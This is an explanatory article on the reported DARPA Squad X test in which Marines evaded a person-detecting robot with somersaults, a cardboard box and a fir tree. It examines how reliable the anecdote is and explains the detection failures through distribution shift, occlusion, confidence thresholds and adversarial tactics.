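# How US Marines Evaded a DARPA Robot Trained to Detect People

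## What happened when the Marines tested the robot?

In a field test for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), eight US Marines tried to reach and touch a robot whose software had spent the previous six days learning to detect people. The robot detected none of them. Two of the Marines somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a stripped fir tree. The test was part of Squad X, an effort to equip infantry squads with robots, drones and sensors. It became public in January 2023 through excerpts from Paul Scharre's then-forthcoming book, *Four Battlegrounds: Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

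Scharre, who writes about military technology, led a reconnaissance team in the Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to *The AI battlefield* (2023), a profile by his old university, WashU. He then helped set policy on autonomous systems at the Office of the Secretary of Defense. He is now executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, according to its staff page, *Paul Scharre*.

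He heard the story from Phil Root, the Army officer who had been in charge of the robot as manager of DARPA's Squad X programme. According to his official DARPA biography, *Philip Root*, he flew Apache helicopters for most of a decade, earned a doctorate in aerospace engineering at MIT and came to DARPA to work on the overlap of AI, autonomy and military operations. In June 2019 he left the programme manager's job to become deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office.

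### Six days of walking, then a game

The fullest press account is Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, which draws on the book and on an interview with Scharre. Scharre told the outlet that DARPA wanted a system that could identify people in "complex urban environments" and sense anyone approaching the squad. People are hard for such a system to identify. Root had told Scharre that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, but a person walking looks different from a person standing, and a person with a weapon looks different again.

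The software needed examples, so a squad of Marines walked around in front of the robot for six days while the DARPA team trained the system to recognise them.

On the seventh day, the team turned the exercise into a contest. They parked the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and had the Marines approach it, "starting from a long distance away", according to the book as quoted in *DARPA dweebs spent 6 days training a robot to detect humans*. Any Marine who touched the robot without being detected would win. Explaining the game to Scharre, Root said, "I wanted to see, game on, what would happen."

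The robot was in a traffic circle with open ground around it, so a Marine who wanted cover for the last stretch would probably have to carry it. The Marines in the box and the one behind the tree did this.

The somersaulting pair had no cover and tumbled 300 metres towards the robot. The two under the cardboard box approached it together. "You could hear them giggling the whole time," Root told Scharre.

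Root's favourite was the Marine with the tree. The book says he "field-stripped" a fir, a joke on the soldier's term for taking a rifle apart to clean it, and then "walked like a fir tree". Task & Purpose reports that he held the stripped tree in front of him as he advanced. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* quotes a page of the book that says an onlooker could see his smile and not much else.

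Those three tactics account for five of the eight Marines. Press accounts don't describe what the other three did, but Root said of all eight that "not a single one got detected."

Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) includes a DARPA spokesperson's reply to a reporter's questions after the excerpts began to circulate. The spokesperson, who had not read the book, said the story appeared to refer to an early prototype test in the Squad X Core Technologies programme, which was meant to improve a squad's awareness by detecting approaching people. In the next experiment, the spokesperson said, the team's detection ability "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment". That may well be right, but the statement included no figures or description of the environment, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. It does place the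 robot in a particular programme, which helps in working out what sort of machine it was.

### What Squad X was for

Squad X grew out of a complaint that much useful equipment was too heavy for a squad on foot, or too fiddly to operate under fire. Vehicles and aircraft can carry radars, computers and guided weapons for their crews, but foot soldiers have to carry whatever they use. DARPA's *Squad X Core Technologies Takes First Steps toward Improving Capabilities* (2015) announced contracts with nine organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and the software company Kitware, to develop lighter tools that a squad could carry.

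The four areas of work were precision weapons, disrupting enemy communications and drones, what DARPA called squad autonomy, and squad sensing. Squad autonomy used robots and drones to help squad members keep track of their own and each other's positions where GPS does not work. The robot in the traffic circle fits best under squad sensing, which aimed to detect potential threats at the speed at which a squad moves (walking, with occasional bursts of running). DARPA's programme page, *Squad X Core Technologies*, lists "autonomous threat detection" and merging data from several sources among the capabilities wanted in that area.

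A second programme, Squad X Experimentation, combined some of these technologies with off-the-shelf ones and tested the resulting prototypes with troops. Root managed both programmes. DARPA now lists Squad X Experimentation as complete.

The published trials took place at Twentynine Palms, a Marine Corps training base in the California desert. DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) describes the first, a week of tests in which Marine squads worked with ground robots and drones from two contractors. Lockheed Martin's robots carried sensors for finding enemy positions, so that the Marines could fire a guided 40 mm grenade before the enemy noticed them moving. The other contractor, CACI, focused on radio signals and on locating and attacking their sources. Root claimed that by the end of the week a squad could complete a mission that would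 normally take a platoon, a unit made up of several squads.

Early in 2019 the Marines returned for another test, moving between open desert and mock city blocks. In the Lockheed Martin system, ground and air vehicles scouted ahead of the squad, watched its flanks, and reported to squad members' handheld devices. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) lists the vehicles' equipment as combinations of "live and simulated electronic surveillance tools, ground radar, and camera-based sensing".

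Root described the same use of simulation in an interview for Fox News' *Soldiers use AI to fire precision grenades, guide drone attacks*, saying that testers could insert simulated radar tracks into the system. A list of the sensors in a Squad X trial may therefore include some that were not physically mounted on a robot. The interview also mentions night-vision and infrared sensors, and acoustic sensors that locate gunfire. One sensor could direct another, so a long-range radar contact might send a nearby drone to film the spot.

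*Knock, knock. Who's there?*, by the defence journalist Adam Stone, gives the most specific description of how a ground robot looked for people. Root told Stone that a robot on the ground may have very little time to detect a threat, so his team had trained the system to recognise doors and windows and give them priority. It could then find people as soon as they emerged. Infrared sensing, which registers heat instead of reflected light, helped with people in shadow, and the system also used motion data. When it found something, the operator could click on a map to see the movement that had triggered the report, a still image and any weapon in view, and judge whether the person was a threat. Root told DARPA's writers that a human would take part in any lethal action.

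This describes the family of machines and may not all apply to the robot in the traffic circle. Neither the press accounts of the book nor DARPA's statements specify which sensors that robot carried or which it used that day. It may have had a single camera, or a camera and an infrared imager with only the camera feeding the detector. The accounts also don't identify the company that built the software. Kitware developed person detection for squads under the name THREAT X. Defense Media Network's *Kitware Inc* describes a system that used deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks) to alert squad members to threats out of their line of sight, but nothing links THREAT X to the robot that the Marines beat.

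### How a detector comes to report a person

The robot used a detector, a program that marks where objects of a given kind, here people, appear in sensor data. Detectors are common. Google's *Ask a Techspert* describes one inside a home security camera, where it takes in video frames and draws a box around each object of interest, such as a package or a car. A military detector of this type does the same basic job with different objects and in worse conditions.

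Engineers collect examples, called training data, from which a detector learns what a person looks like, rather than writing a rule for it. For camera images, human annotators usually draw a tight box around every person in each picture. The detector, a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, processes a picture and produces its own boxes. A formula measures how far these are from the annotators' boxes, and a training program shifts the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This is repeated many times across the whole collection. Everything outside the annotators' boxes counts as background, so the detector learns both what to find and what to ignore from the same pictures.

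Engineers usually take a network already trained on a large, general collection of images and train it further on pictures from the place where it will work. Images from six days of Marines walking around would suit that second stage, although the accounts do not describe the Squad X team's procedure in this much detail.

A trained detector gives each candidate box a score, typically between 0 and 1, for how closely its contents resemble what it has learned to classify as a person. A walking man in good light might get 0.95, a man half behind a wall 0.6, and a fence post 0.2. Someone then has to choose a confidence threshold, the score a possible detection must reach before the system reports it. At a threshold of 0.5, the system reports both men but not the post. At 0.7, the squad gets no alert about the man behind the wall, although the detector still gave him a score.

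Two measures describe how well the arrangement works. Recall is the share of people present that the detector finds:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{people present and reported}}{\text{all people present}}$$

A false alarm is a report of a person where there is none. Researchers often call a false alarm a "false positive" and a missed person a "false negative." To score a test, engineers compare the detector's boxes with the annotators' boxes and count a person as found if the two boxes overlap enough. A common rule requires the overlap to be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

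Lowering the detector's threshold never reduces recall, but it can add false alarms. In an invented example with 100 people in a set of pictures, the detector might find 90 of them with 20 false alarms at a threshold of 0.5, and only 70 with 3 false alarms at 0.8. A very low threshold is impractical because a camera produces so many frames. At ten frames a second, it produces 864,000 a day, so a detector that raised a false alarm in just one frame out of 100,000 would still send the squad eight or nine false alarms daily. After checking several of these and finding nobody, the Marines would probably stop checking.

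Better detectors ease the trade-off, since they score people higher and fence posts lower. An older military paper, *Detection of people in military and security context images*, tried to improve the detection of soldiers, whose bodies can be partly hidden by walls, weapons or combat postures. Its method models a person as a set of movable parts. The researchers judged it promising for people who were partly hidden, with fewer misses and fewer false alarms than existing methods.

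On the seventh day, the robot detected none of the eight approaches, so its recall per approach was zero. This is worse than it may sound, because the detector had many chances to spot each Marine. Suppose the somersaulting pair took five minutes to cover their 300 metres and the detector examined ten frames a second. It would have examined 3,000 frames, and a detection in any one of them would have ended the attempt. If the chance of detection were only one in a thousand for each frame, independent of the others, a Marine would get through about 5 times in 100 (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05).

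Real video frames are not independent, because each looks much like the one before it. A detector that misses a person once is therefore likely to keep missing them, and some systems wait for several detections in a row before they alert anyone. Still, if the robot worked in the usual way, the Marines' scores must have stayed below the detection threshold for nearly the whole of every approach. The published accounts don't include the threshold or the number of false alarms the robot raised while it was missing Marines.

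## How reliable is the story?

Everything publicly known about the contest comes from Phil Root, who described it to Scharre for *Four Battlegrounds*. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, posted excerpts on Twitter in January 2023, some weeks before the book went on sale, and news sites picked up the story. Fudzilla's *Military Robot defeated by cardboard box* (2023) appeared on 20 January, and Task & Purpose published its interview with Scharre four days later.

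The page Joshi posted called the witness only "Phil", so HotHardware credited the anecdotes to an unknown source of that name. Task & Purpose gave his full name and job, but it took his quotes from the book and interviewed only Scharre.

### One named witness

There appears to be no public DARPA report on the test, no account from any of the eight Marines and no fuller version from Root. He gave at least two long interviews about Squad X to the defence press, one to Stone and one for C4ISRNET's *31st MEU tests artificial intelligence sensing gear*, but neither article mentions the game. DARPA's announcements describe successes. The closest they come to a hint is in the 2019 account of the desert trials, where a Marine staff sergeant welcomes the chance to learn what the technology can do and, "more specifically, what it can't do", but gives no example.

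The DARPA spokesperson's reply to Business Insider gives the story some support. The spokesperson stressed how well the next experiment went, which would be odd if this one had gone well. But the spokesperson said only that the story "appears to reference" a Squad X test, and did not confirm the count of eight or any of the tactics.

The story rests on one named witness, Root, who is a fairly good one. He was in charge of the robot, his remark about the giggling suggests that he was there, and the story makes his own programme look foolish, so he had little reason to invent it. The details are less certain than the outline, because people tidy a funny story as they retell it and Root may have been recalling events from several years earlier. For example, if a forward roll covers about two metres, each Marine would have needed some 150 in a row to somersault the reported 300 metres. Fit young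 men might manage that, but 300 metres could also be how far from the robot they started, with somersaults only for the last part.

### What nobody has published

The gaps in the account are large:

- the date and place of the test
- the sensor that fed the detector, and the model that processed its data
- the confidence threshold
- the detector's recall on Marines who were simply walking that day
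- the number of false alarms
- what three of the eight Marines did

*Marines Evaded a Military Robot by Hiding Inside a Cardboard Box* quotes Scharre's explanation in the book that the AI "had been trained to detect humans walking" and so missed people who did something else. This is probably right, but the most important check is whether the robot was still detecting walking Marines on the seventh day. If it detected nine in ten walkers that morning, the tricks explain the misses. If someone had knocked the camera out of line overnight, or the low sun was shining into it, the robot might have missed the eight Marines even if they had walked up normally. The published accounts don't rule this out, although a team that had spent six days with the system would probably have noticed a dead sensor.

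### When and where it probably happened

The test most likely took place between 2016 and late 2018, but this is only an inference from Root's career and the programme's history. DARPA launched Squad X Core Technologies in February 2015 under a different manager, Major Christopher Orlowski (*Squad X Core Technologies Seeks to Bring Technological Advances to the Infantry*, 2015). It chose the companies to develop the technology that December, so a prototype was unlikely to be ready for Marines before 2016. By November 2018, when DARPA reported the first trial of Squad X Experimentation, Root was managing both programmes. That trial used sensing tools from Core Technologies, so an "early prototype test" in Core Technologies most likely came before then.

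The later end of that range is uncertain. Root gave up his post as programme manager in June 2019, but C4ISRNET, reporting on the last Squad X experiments, describes him as still running the programme as a deputy director. His job title gives a firmer limit. Task & Purpose calls him deputy director of the Defense Sciences Office, a post he left in February 2022, according to DARPA. If the title came from the book, Scharre probably interviewed him before then, and the test must have taken place before the interview.

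It is harder to establish where the test took place. The trials that DARPA publicised were held at Twentynine Palms, in the Mojave Desert, where a Marine would be unlikely to find a fir tree, since firs grow in cool, damp or mountainous country. C4ISRNET says that "many" of the Squad X experiments took place there, so others may have been held elsewhere, and a base in wooded country would suit the story better. Root may also have used "fir" loosely for whatever evergreen was growing beside the road, or somebody may have brought the tree in. If the test did happen elsewhere, that would help to explain why none of the publicity about the desert trials mentions it.

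### How the story changed in retelling

Dozens of articles, posts and videos repeat the story, but they count as one source because they all trace back to the same few paragraphs of Scharre's book. Several of the changes they made to the story affect what a reader would conclude.

Several retellings misdescribed the robot. Task & Purpose called it an "AI security camera" in a headline that Scharre's own think tank repeated on its website. HotHardware described a test of "motion detection", but then the result would be hard to explain, because a somersaulting Marine moves a great deal. WashU's June 2023 version called the robot an "AI sensor" and gave the somersaults' distance as 300 yards instead of 300 metres. Business Insider described one early prototype as "state-of-the-art robots used by the Pentagon".

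Business Insider also wrote that the Marines devised the game and placed the robot in the traffic circle. Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes* repeated that they had placed it. If they had, they could have chosen a spot that suited them. But in the book's wording, as *DARPA dweebs spent 6 days training a robot to detect humans* quotes it, "they" parked the robot and "the Marines" had to reach it. These seem to be different people, and Root's "I wanted to see" suggests that the contest was his idea. Fudzilla wrote that DARPA used the Marines' attempts to defeat the robot to train it, but in the book the contest came after the training.

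Retellings also changed the detail about the tree. In Business Insider's version, the Marine takes branches from the fir instead of stripping the whole tree. *Man vs. Machine*, in the newsletter Future Proof Me, says he taped branches to his limbs and that the test took place in 2023, in an open field, in front of engineers who thought they had already won. None of these details has any visible basis in the book, and the date is almost certainly wrong; 2023 is when the public heard about the test.

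That error undoes the caveat Scharre gave Task & Purpose at the outset, that AI was advancing rapidly and the result did not indicate what it could do in 2023. If the dating above is right, the detector was probably at least four years old when the story broke. The viral site Rude Vulture, in an otherwise sensational version, keeps the caveat and dates the test only to "a while back", which is about as precisely as anyone can date it. Scharre also made a broader claim that he thought would last. He said that algorithms are brittle, that there will always be "edge cases" they handle badly, and that a military's opponents look for them. One test of one prototype can illustrate that claim but is not enough to establish it.

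### The tank detector that learned the weather

A story like this deserves strict scrutiny. For decades, computer science teachers have told a similar one about the US Army. In that story, researchers train a neural network on photographs of woods, some with tanks hidden among the trees and some without. It then sorts a second set of photographs, held back from training, without a mistake. When the Army tries it on new pictures, it does no better than chance. Eventually someone notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the pictures of empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

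Gwern Branwen collected versions of this tale in the essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that it probably never happened. Almost every detail varies between versions. In the earliest full printed version Branwen found, from 1992, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus says the tanks were photographed in sunshine, while later writers say it was cloudy. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed two rolls of film that had been developed differently. Others set the story in the 1980s or the Gulf War, or say the network was trained to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. No version can be traced to a report, a named researcher or a date.

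The tank story's origin is disputed. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that it came from him. About fifty years earlier, after a talk in Los Angeles, he had suggested that a network trained to find tanks was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone ever showed he was right. Branwen suspects that the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who built a tank recogniser for aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. If Branwen is right, a fairly successful project became known as a famous failure because people repeated Fredkin's suggestion as fact. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, nevertheless lists the story as Incident 29, with *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* among the attached reports.

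The Marines' story is better documented than the tank tale, and it would be unreasonable to treat both as folklore. A named official who ran the project described the test himself, a named author quoted him in print, and the programme was real, with a spokesperson who recognised the experiment. The tank tale has no such support. The Marines' story does resemble it in some uncomfortable ways. It is funny, has a moral, involves the US military, and picked up false details within days of becoming public, though anyone can check a retelling against the book.

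### How much can eight Marines prove?

Suppose that Root's count is exactly right. Eight successes out of eight still don't show that the tricks would always work. If each attempt had the same chance $p$ of succeeding, and the attempts were independent, the chance of eight successes in a row would be $p^8$. A standard way to set a lower limit is to find the value of $p$ at which so good a result would happen only 2.5% of the time, which gives the bottom end of a 95% confidence interval:

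$$p^8 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/8} \approx 0.63$$

The result is compatible with a true evasion rate from about 63% to 100%. Even 63% would be very bad for a machine meant to warn a squad of approaching people.

But the attempts were not independent. Two Marines under one box either both get through or both get caught, so they count as one attempt, and much the same is true of two men tumbling along together. Counting each described tactic once leaves three attempts and reduces the lower bound to 29%. The three Marines whose methods nobody has described would add one attempt if they went as a group, or three if they went separately.

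| How the successes are counted | Attempts | Lower bound on evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every Marine separately | 8 | 63% |
| Three described tactics, plus three separate Marines | 6 | 54% |
| Three described tactics, plus one group of three | 4 | 40% |
| Three described tactics only | 3 | 29% |

All these figures assume that the attempts were otherwise independent. If a single fault, such as a misaligned camera, caused every miss, the whole day counts as one observation and the lower bound falls to 2.5%, which rules out very little.

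The arithmetic also assumes that the story would have reached the public whatever the score, which seems unlikely. If the robot had caught five of the eight Marines, Root's anecdote would have been duller and Scharre might well have left it out. DARPA runs many tests, and the public mostly hears about the ones with striking results. If there were 50 such contests, and each of the eight Marines in each contest had an even chance of getting through, the chance that all eight would get through in any one contest would be about 1 in 256. The chance of this happening in at least one of the 50 would be about 18%.

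## Why would a detector miss a tumbling, boxed or leaf-covered person?

According to Task & Purpose, Scharre's book attributes the misses to distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on, here pictures of people walking, and the data it processes in use. That is probably the right explanation for the somersaults, but only part of the explanation for the box and the tree, because those Marines were barely visible and the images contained little for a detector to recognize as a person.

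### What training leaves open

Take a patch of a camera image, $x$, and its correct label, $y$, which is either "person" or "background". Training adjusts the detector, $f$, to make its average error over a long list of such pairs as small as possible:

$$R_{\text{train}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, and $L$ measures how far the detector's score is from the right label. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this average the empirical risk. It estimates the expected error over the whole population of pictures that the examples came from, because nobody can compute that error directly. The probability distribution $P_{\text{train}}(x, y)$ gives how often each kind of picture appears in that population and with which label. For the DARPA robot, the population was roughly everything its sensor might have recorded while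 a squad of Marines walked around for six days.

The squad cares about the detector's average error on the pictures it sees after training, which are drawn from $P_{\text{use}}(x, y)$. Distribution shift means that this distribution differs from the training distribution. If the two are the same and the list of training pictures is long enough, a detector with a low average error in training should also have a low average error in use. If they differ, the training error may be a poor predictor of the error in use.

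In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) use $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is a picture and $y$ is its label, to distinguish two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes, so different pictures turn up, but the right label for any given picture stays the same. Their example is a detector that learned from dogs sitting on grass and then meets a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, which should still be labeled a dog. In concept shift, which they also call semantic shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same picture can need a different label than before.

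A detector's training error is a sum over its training pictures, so it doesn't measure performance on kinds of pictures that are missing. Suppose no training picture shows a man upside down. Two detectors could agree on every training picture, and so have identical training errors, while one scored upside-down men at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. Nothing in the training procedure would favour the better one. Similarly, Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the label probabilities implied by a training distribution are arbitrary where that distribution puts no weight.

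A few training examples may not help much either. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProME* that rare groups contribute little to the average error, so training can reach high overall accuracy while accuracy on those groups stays low.

The detector's score for an upside-down man may be arbitrary, but it could still happen to be high. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with equally good results on ordinary test data behaved differently under stress tests, depending on choices as trivial as the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values. So if the DARPA team had trained the same software again on the same six days of data, the resulting robot could conceivably have detected the somersaulting pair. And if the team started from a network already trained on a large general collection of photographs,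 that collection probably included a few upside-down people, such as gymnasts.

Small shifts from the training data are also safer than large ones. Chen and Xia derive an upper limit on the error in use by adding two terms to the training-side error, one for how far the pictures have shifted and one for how far the labels have. Each term is scaled by how sharply the error can change in response. A Marine with a limp differs only slightly from one without, but a Marine with his boots in the air differs so much from both that the limit is too high to be of much use.

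### Tanks and people

Root remarked that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, while a person's appearance keeps changing. This difference affects how much of $P(x)$ a training set can cover. A tank is a rigid box with a turret, so its outline on a road depends mostly on the viewing angle and where the turret points. A few hundred pictures from all sides would cover most of what a camera is likely to record.

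A human body has dozens of joints. If just ten of them could each take three different positions, they would make $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, outlines, without counting the changes from turning round or wearing a pack. Many of these poses are uncomfortable or impossible, but someone walking repeats only a short sequence of them, so by the sixth day the team was probably recording the same poses again.

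A detector might well mistake a tank for something else too, if the tank were on its roof. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) rendered 3D models of familiar objects, such as a fire truck, in unusual orientations. Neural networks misclassified 97% of the possible poses of objects they recognised easily in their normal position. About three quarters of the poses that fooled one image classifier also fooled YOLOv3, a detector with different training data. Unlike a tank, though, a Marine can easily turn upside down while approaching a robot.

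### The somersaults

*Pedestrian Detection*, by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, divides image datasets into "person" datasets, which show people in any pose, and "pedestrian" datasets, which show upright people standing or walking. Data from six days of Marines walking around belongs in the pedestrian category.

A detector can do well on such data by looking for a simple pattern, perhaps a tall, narrow shape that is round at the top and forked at the bottom. Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut if it matches the label in common cases but fails in rare ones. Wang and colleagues give the example of Waterbirds, a standard test dataset in which a network can guess the type of bird from the background. Nobody outside the project knows which features the DARPA detector relied on, but training on six days of pictures of walkers would have done little to penalise a pattern that only matched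 upright people.

A somersaulting Marine doesn't fit that recipe. Halfway through a roll, he is about as wide as he is tall, with his head at the bottom and his legs folded or in the air. Any human annotator would still label him a person, because his arms, boots, uniform and occasionally his face are visible. The correct label hasn't changed, only how often such images appear. This is covariate shift in the strict sense, and Scharre's explanation fits it well. The weakness isn't limited to old prototypes. In the computer-rendered scenes of *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026), moving standing figures into other poses cut a detector's recall by roughly 14 to 20 percentage points.

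Unusual poses may not fully explain why the detector missed the tumbling pair. Each forward roll passes through a crouch, and the pair probably got up now and then to recover from dizziness. In those frames, they would have looked much more like the people in the training data. If the system waited for several detections in a row before raising an alert, it could have ignored a Marine who was upright for only a second or so. Otherwise, the pair must have stayed low throughout or been lucky.

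### Cardboard and branches

The box worked mainly by occlusion, which means that another object hides part or all of a person. Dollár and colleagues count a pedestrian as partially occluded when 1 to 35% of the body's area is hidden and heavily occluded at 35 to 80%. They found that when more than 80% is hidden, the person has typically disappeared completely. Two men under a cardboard box would have been close to 100% occluded.

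If two photographs show the same box on the same road, one with Marines inside it and one without, and they match pixel for pixel, any detector that works on single frames must give both the same score. The best score it could give is the probability that a box like this has somebody in it. If one such box in 1,000 is occupied, that score is 0.001, which is far below any usable confidence threshold, so even a perfectly trained detector would miss the Marines.

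So a single frame lacked the information, and that is a different problem from distribution shift. There was probably some shift as well. On ordinary roads, hardly any boxes contain people. On the seventh day, the box that came towards the robot contained two, so the same picture now deserved a very different score, which is concept shift. (If the six days of training included no boxes at all, even this is hard to state precisely. Chen and Xia show that the usual measures of concept shift break down for pictures that the training distribution doesn't cover, because there is no definite "before" to compare with.)

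A series of frames can show movement that no single frame shows. A box that has come 50 metres closer in the past minute is suspicious, even if it looks ordinary in every frame. The guards in *Metal Gear*, the video game series that made the box trick famous, react to this kind of movement. PC Gamer's *Marines use Metal Gear cardboard box trick to fool AI robot* explains that a player can hide under an upturned box and shuffle past the guards, but the disguise fails if the player moves while a guard is watching. These guards are fairly simple programs, yet they respond to a moving box, which the DARPA robot failed to do.

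The detector had few or no training examples resembling the tumbling Marines, but it may have had many resembling the Marine behind the fir tree. Any trees in the training pictures counted as background, so training lowered their scores. The team had therefore trained the detector to give a low score to something green and branching.

The fir tree disguise was partly a concept shift, because a tree-like patch had meant background for six days and now meant a Marine. It also hid information about the person. The man's smile and any exposed fingers or boots were still evidence, so a single frame of the tree probably gave a detector more to work with than one of the box, but much less than one of the somersaults. The field check in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) suggests that current aerial detectors have a related difficulty. The systems it tried almost never ranked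 a still person in ordinary clothes, sitting at a tree or half under its canopy, among their top 16 candidates.

### Could something simpler explain the misses?

Distribution shift is an attractive explanation partly because it makes a good lesson. Duller faults can also make a detector miss people.

The detector more likely missed the tumbling Marines because of the shift and its confidence threshold together than because the threshold alone was too high. The unfamiliar pose would have lowered a tumbler's score below a threshold that suited walkers. If the threshold alone was high enough to hide a man in plain view at close range, it should have hidden ordinary walkers too, and the team had six days to notice. No threshold would have worked well for the box, because one low enough to report two Marines under cardboard would also report every empty box.

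A motion filter is a more plausible explanation. According to Stone's interview with Root, the Squad X system used motion data, and a filter tuned to walking could have rejected all three disguises. *Moving Like a Human* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) describes a recent filter of this type, built for small drones. A walking person moves steadily across the ground while the outline of the body changes with each stride. Rocks do neither, swaying plants stay in one place, and cloud shadows travel but have no limbs. The software examines 16 frames at a time and rejects anything that doesn't move like a human. Engineers want such a filter because it reduces false detections, which fell from 0.34 to 0.165 per frame on video with no people in it.

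A somersaulting Marine moves with a different rhythm from a walking one. A moving box shows no stride, just as a cloud shadow doesn't, and the same is true of a moving tree if its branches hide the legs of the man carrying it. The filter would therefore explain the Marines' evasion on the seventh day at least as well as a fault in the image detector would.

There is no evidence, however, that the robot had such a filter. If it did, the explanation would be similar, because a filter tuned on people walking would lack the same examples as a detector trained on them. The remedy would differ, since engineers can loosen a filter without retraining the detector.

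Low resolution is easier to check, at least roughly. Assume a camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view (the real sensor is unknown). At a distance of $d$ metres, the camera takes in a strip of the world $2d\tan 30° \approx 1.155d$ metres wide, so a person 1.8 metres tall has a height in pixels of

$$h \approx 1.8 \times \frac{1920}{1.155\,d} \approx \frac{3000}{d}$$

Dollár and colleagues use the same geometry for their car-mounted camera. Its image was coarser, so their formula has 1,800 where this one has 3,000. The last column below assumes that a Marine in mid-roll is about 0.8 metres tall.

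| Distance | Width of the view | Standing Marine | Marine in mid-roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 346 m | 10 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 100 m | 115 m | 30 pixels | 13 pixels |
| 30 m | 35 m | 100 pixels | 44 pixels |
| 10 m | 12 m | 300 pixels | 133 pixels |

Ten pixels is very small for an image of a person. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) notes that one widely used collection classes people of up to 20 pixels as "tiny". *Too Far to See?* (2017), from about the time of the test, cites a detector with an average miss rate of 3.3% for pedestrians at least 80 pixels tall and 60.5% for smaller ones. With the assumed camera, a standing man is at least 80 pixels tall only within about 37 metres, so for most of the 300 metres the robot might have missed the Marines however they moved.

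But the Marines had to touch the robot, and in the last 30 metres a standing man is at least 100 pixels tall, so distance no longer explains a miss. Tumbling helps a little, because a curled-up Marine doesn't reach 80 pixels until he is about 17 metres away. At one metre a second, he would still spend 17 seconds inside that range, which is 170 frames at ten frames a second. An odd pose also seems to do more than make the outline smaller. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* compared figures of equal height in rendered images, and the gap in recall shrank but did not close.

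The table may overstate how large the Marines appeared to the detector, because many detectors shrink each frame to save time. Shrinking it to 640 pixels wide would divide every height in the table by three, leaving a Marine in mid-roll only 44 pixels tall at 10 metres. Small size could then explain why the detector missed the tumblers for most of their approach, though a standing man at 10 metres would still be 100 pixels tall. The image would have to be very poor to hide someone all the way to arm's length.

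Low resolution did help the man with the tree. A smile 6 centimetres wide would span about 3 pixels at 30 metres and 10 pixels at 10 metres, so for most of his walk his only clearly human visible feature was too small for the detector to use.

Some Marines may also have approached from outside the camera's view, a possibility not mentioned in any of the accounts. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle. If it had a single fixed camera with a 60-degree view, it covered only one sixth of the horizon, and anyone could have come up behind it without a disguise. This can't explain every success, since Marines who knew of a blind side would hardly have bothered with somersaults, but it could explain how some of the three Marines whose methods weren't described avoided detection. A robot meant to warn a squad about approaching people presumably looked in more than one direction, but nobody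 has said so.

### Why an opponent makes the shift worse

The raincoat in Tamang and colleagues' example turns up by chance, whereas the Marines deliberately changed the distribution of images the detector saw, which makes misses much more likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector finds 99% of walkers and 20% of tumblers, and that 5% of the people in a test tumble. Its recall over the whole test is

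$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.20 \approx 0.95$$

Average recall can hide a detector's failure on a rare group. A detector with 95% recall might still score 94% if it missed every tumbling person, because so few people in the test data tumble. For this reason, researchers such as Wang and colleagues also publish worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for whichever group the system handles worst.

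Outside a test, people who merely happen to be passing will mostly walk, and the average describes them well enough. Someone who wants to reach the robot can choose how to come. Write $\lambda_g$ for the share of opponents who use tactic $g$ and $r_g$ for the detector's recall against that tactic. Then

$$\text{recall} = \sum_g \lambda_g r_g, \qquad \sum_g \lambda_g = 1$$

This is a weighted average, so it can't fall below the smallest $r_g$, and it reaches that value when everybody uses the corresponding tactic. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, rely on the same property when they train models for their weakest group, since the most damaging mixture puts all its weight on that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) treats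 worst-group accuracy as a guide to performance when the data lean heavily towards the hardest cases. An enemy has every reason to use the tactic that the detector handles worst. If all the opponents tumble, the recall in the example is 20%.

A planner who relied on the 95% average and treated the attempts as independent would estimate the chance of eight misses in a row at $0.05^8$, or about 4 in 100 billion. But if the same detector misses 80% of tumbling people, the chance that it misses eight in a row is $0.8^8$, or about 17%.

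An opponent only needs to find a case the detector handles badly, not its worst case, and can do so without access to the software. The Marines knew what the robot had been trained on because they had spent six days supplying the data. An enemy could guess that the data mostly showed people walking, since that is how people usually move.

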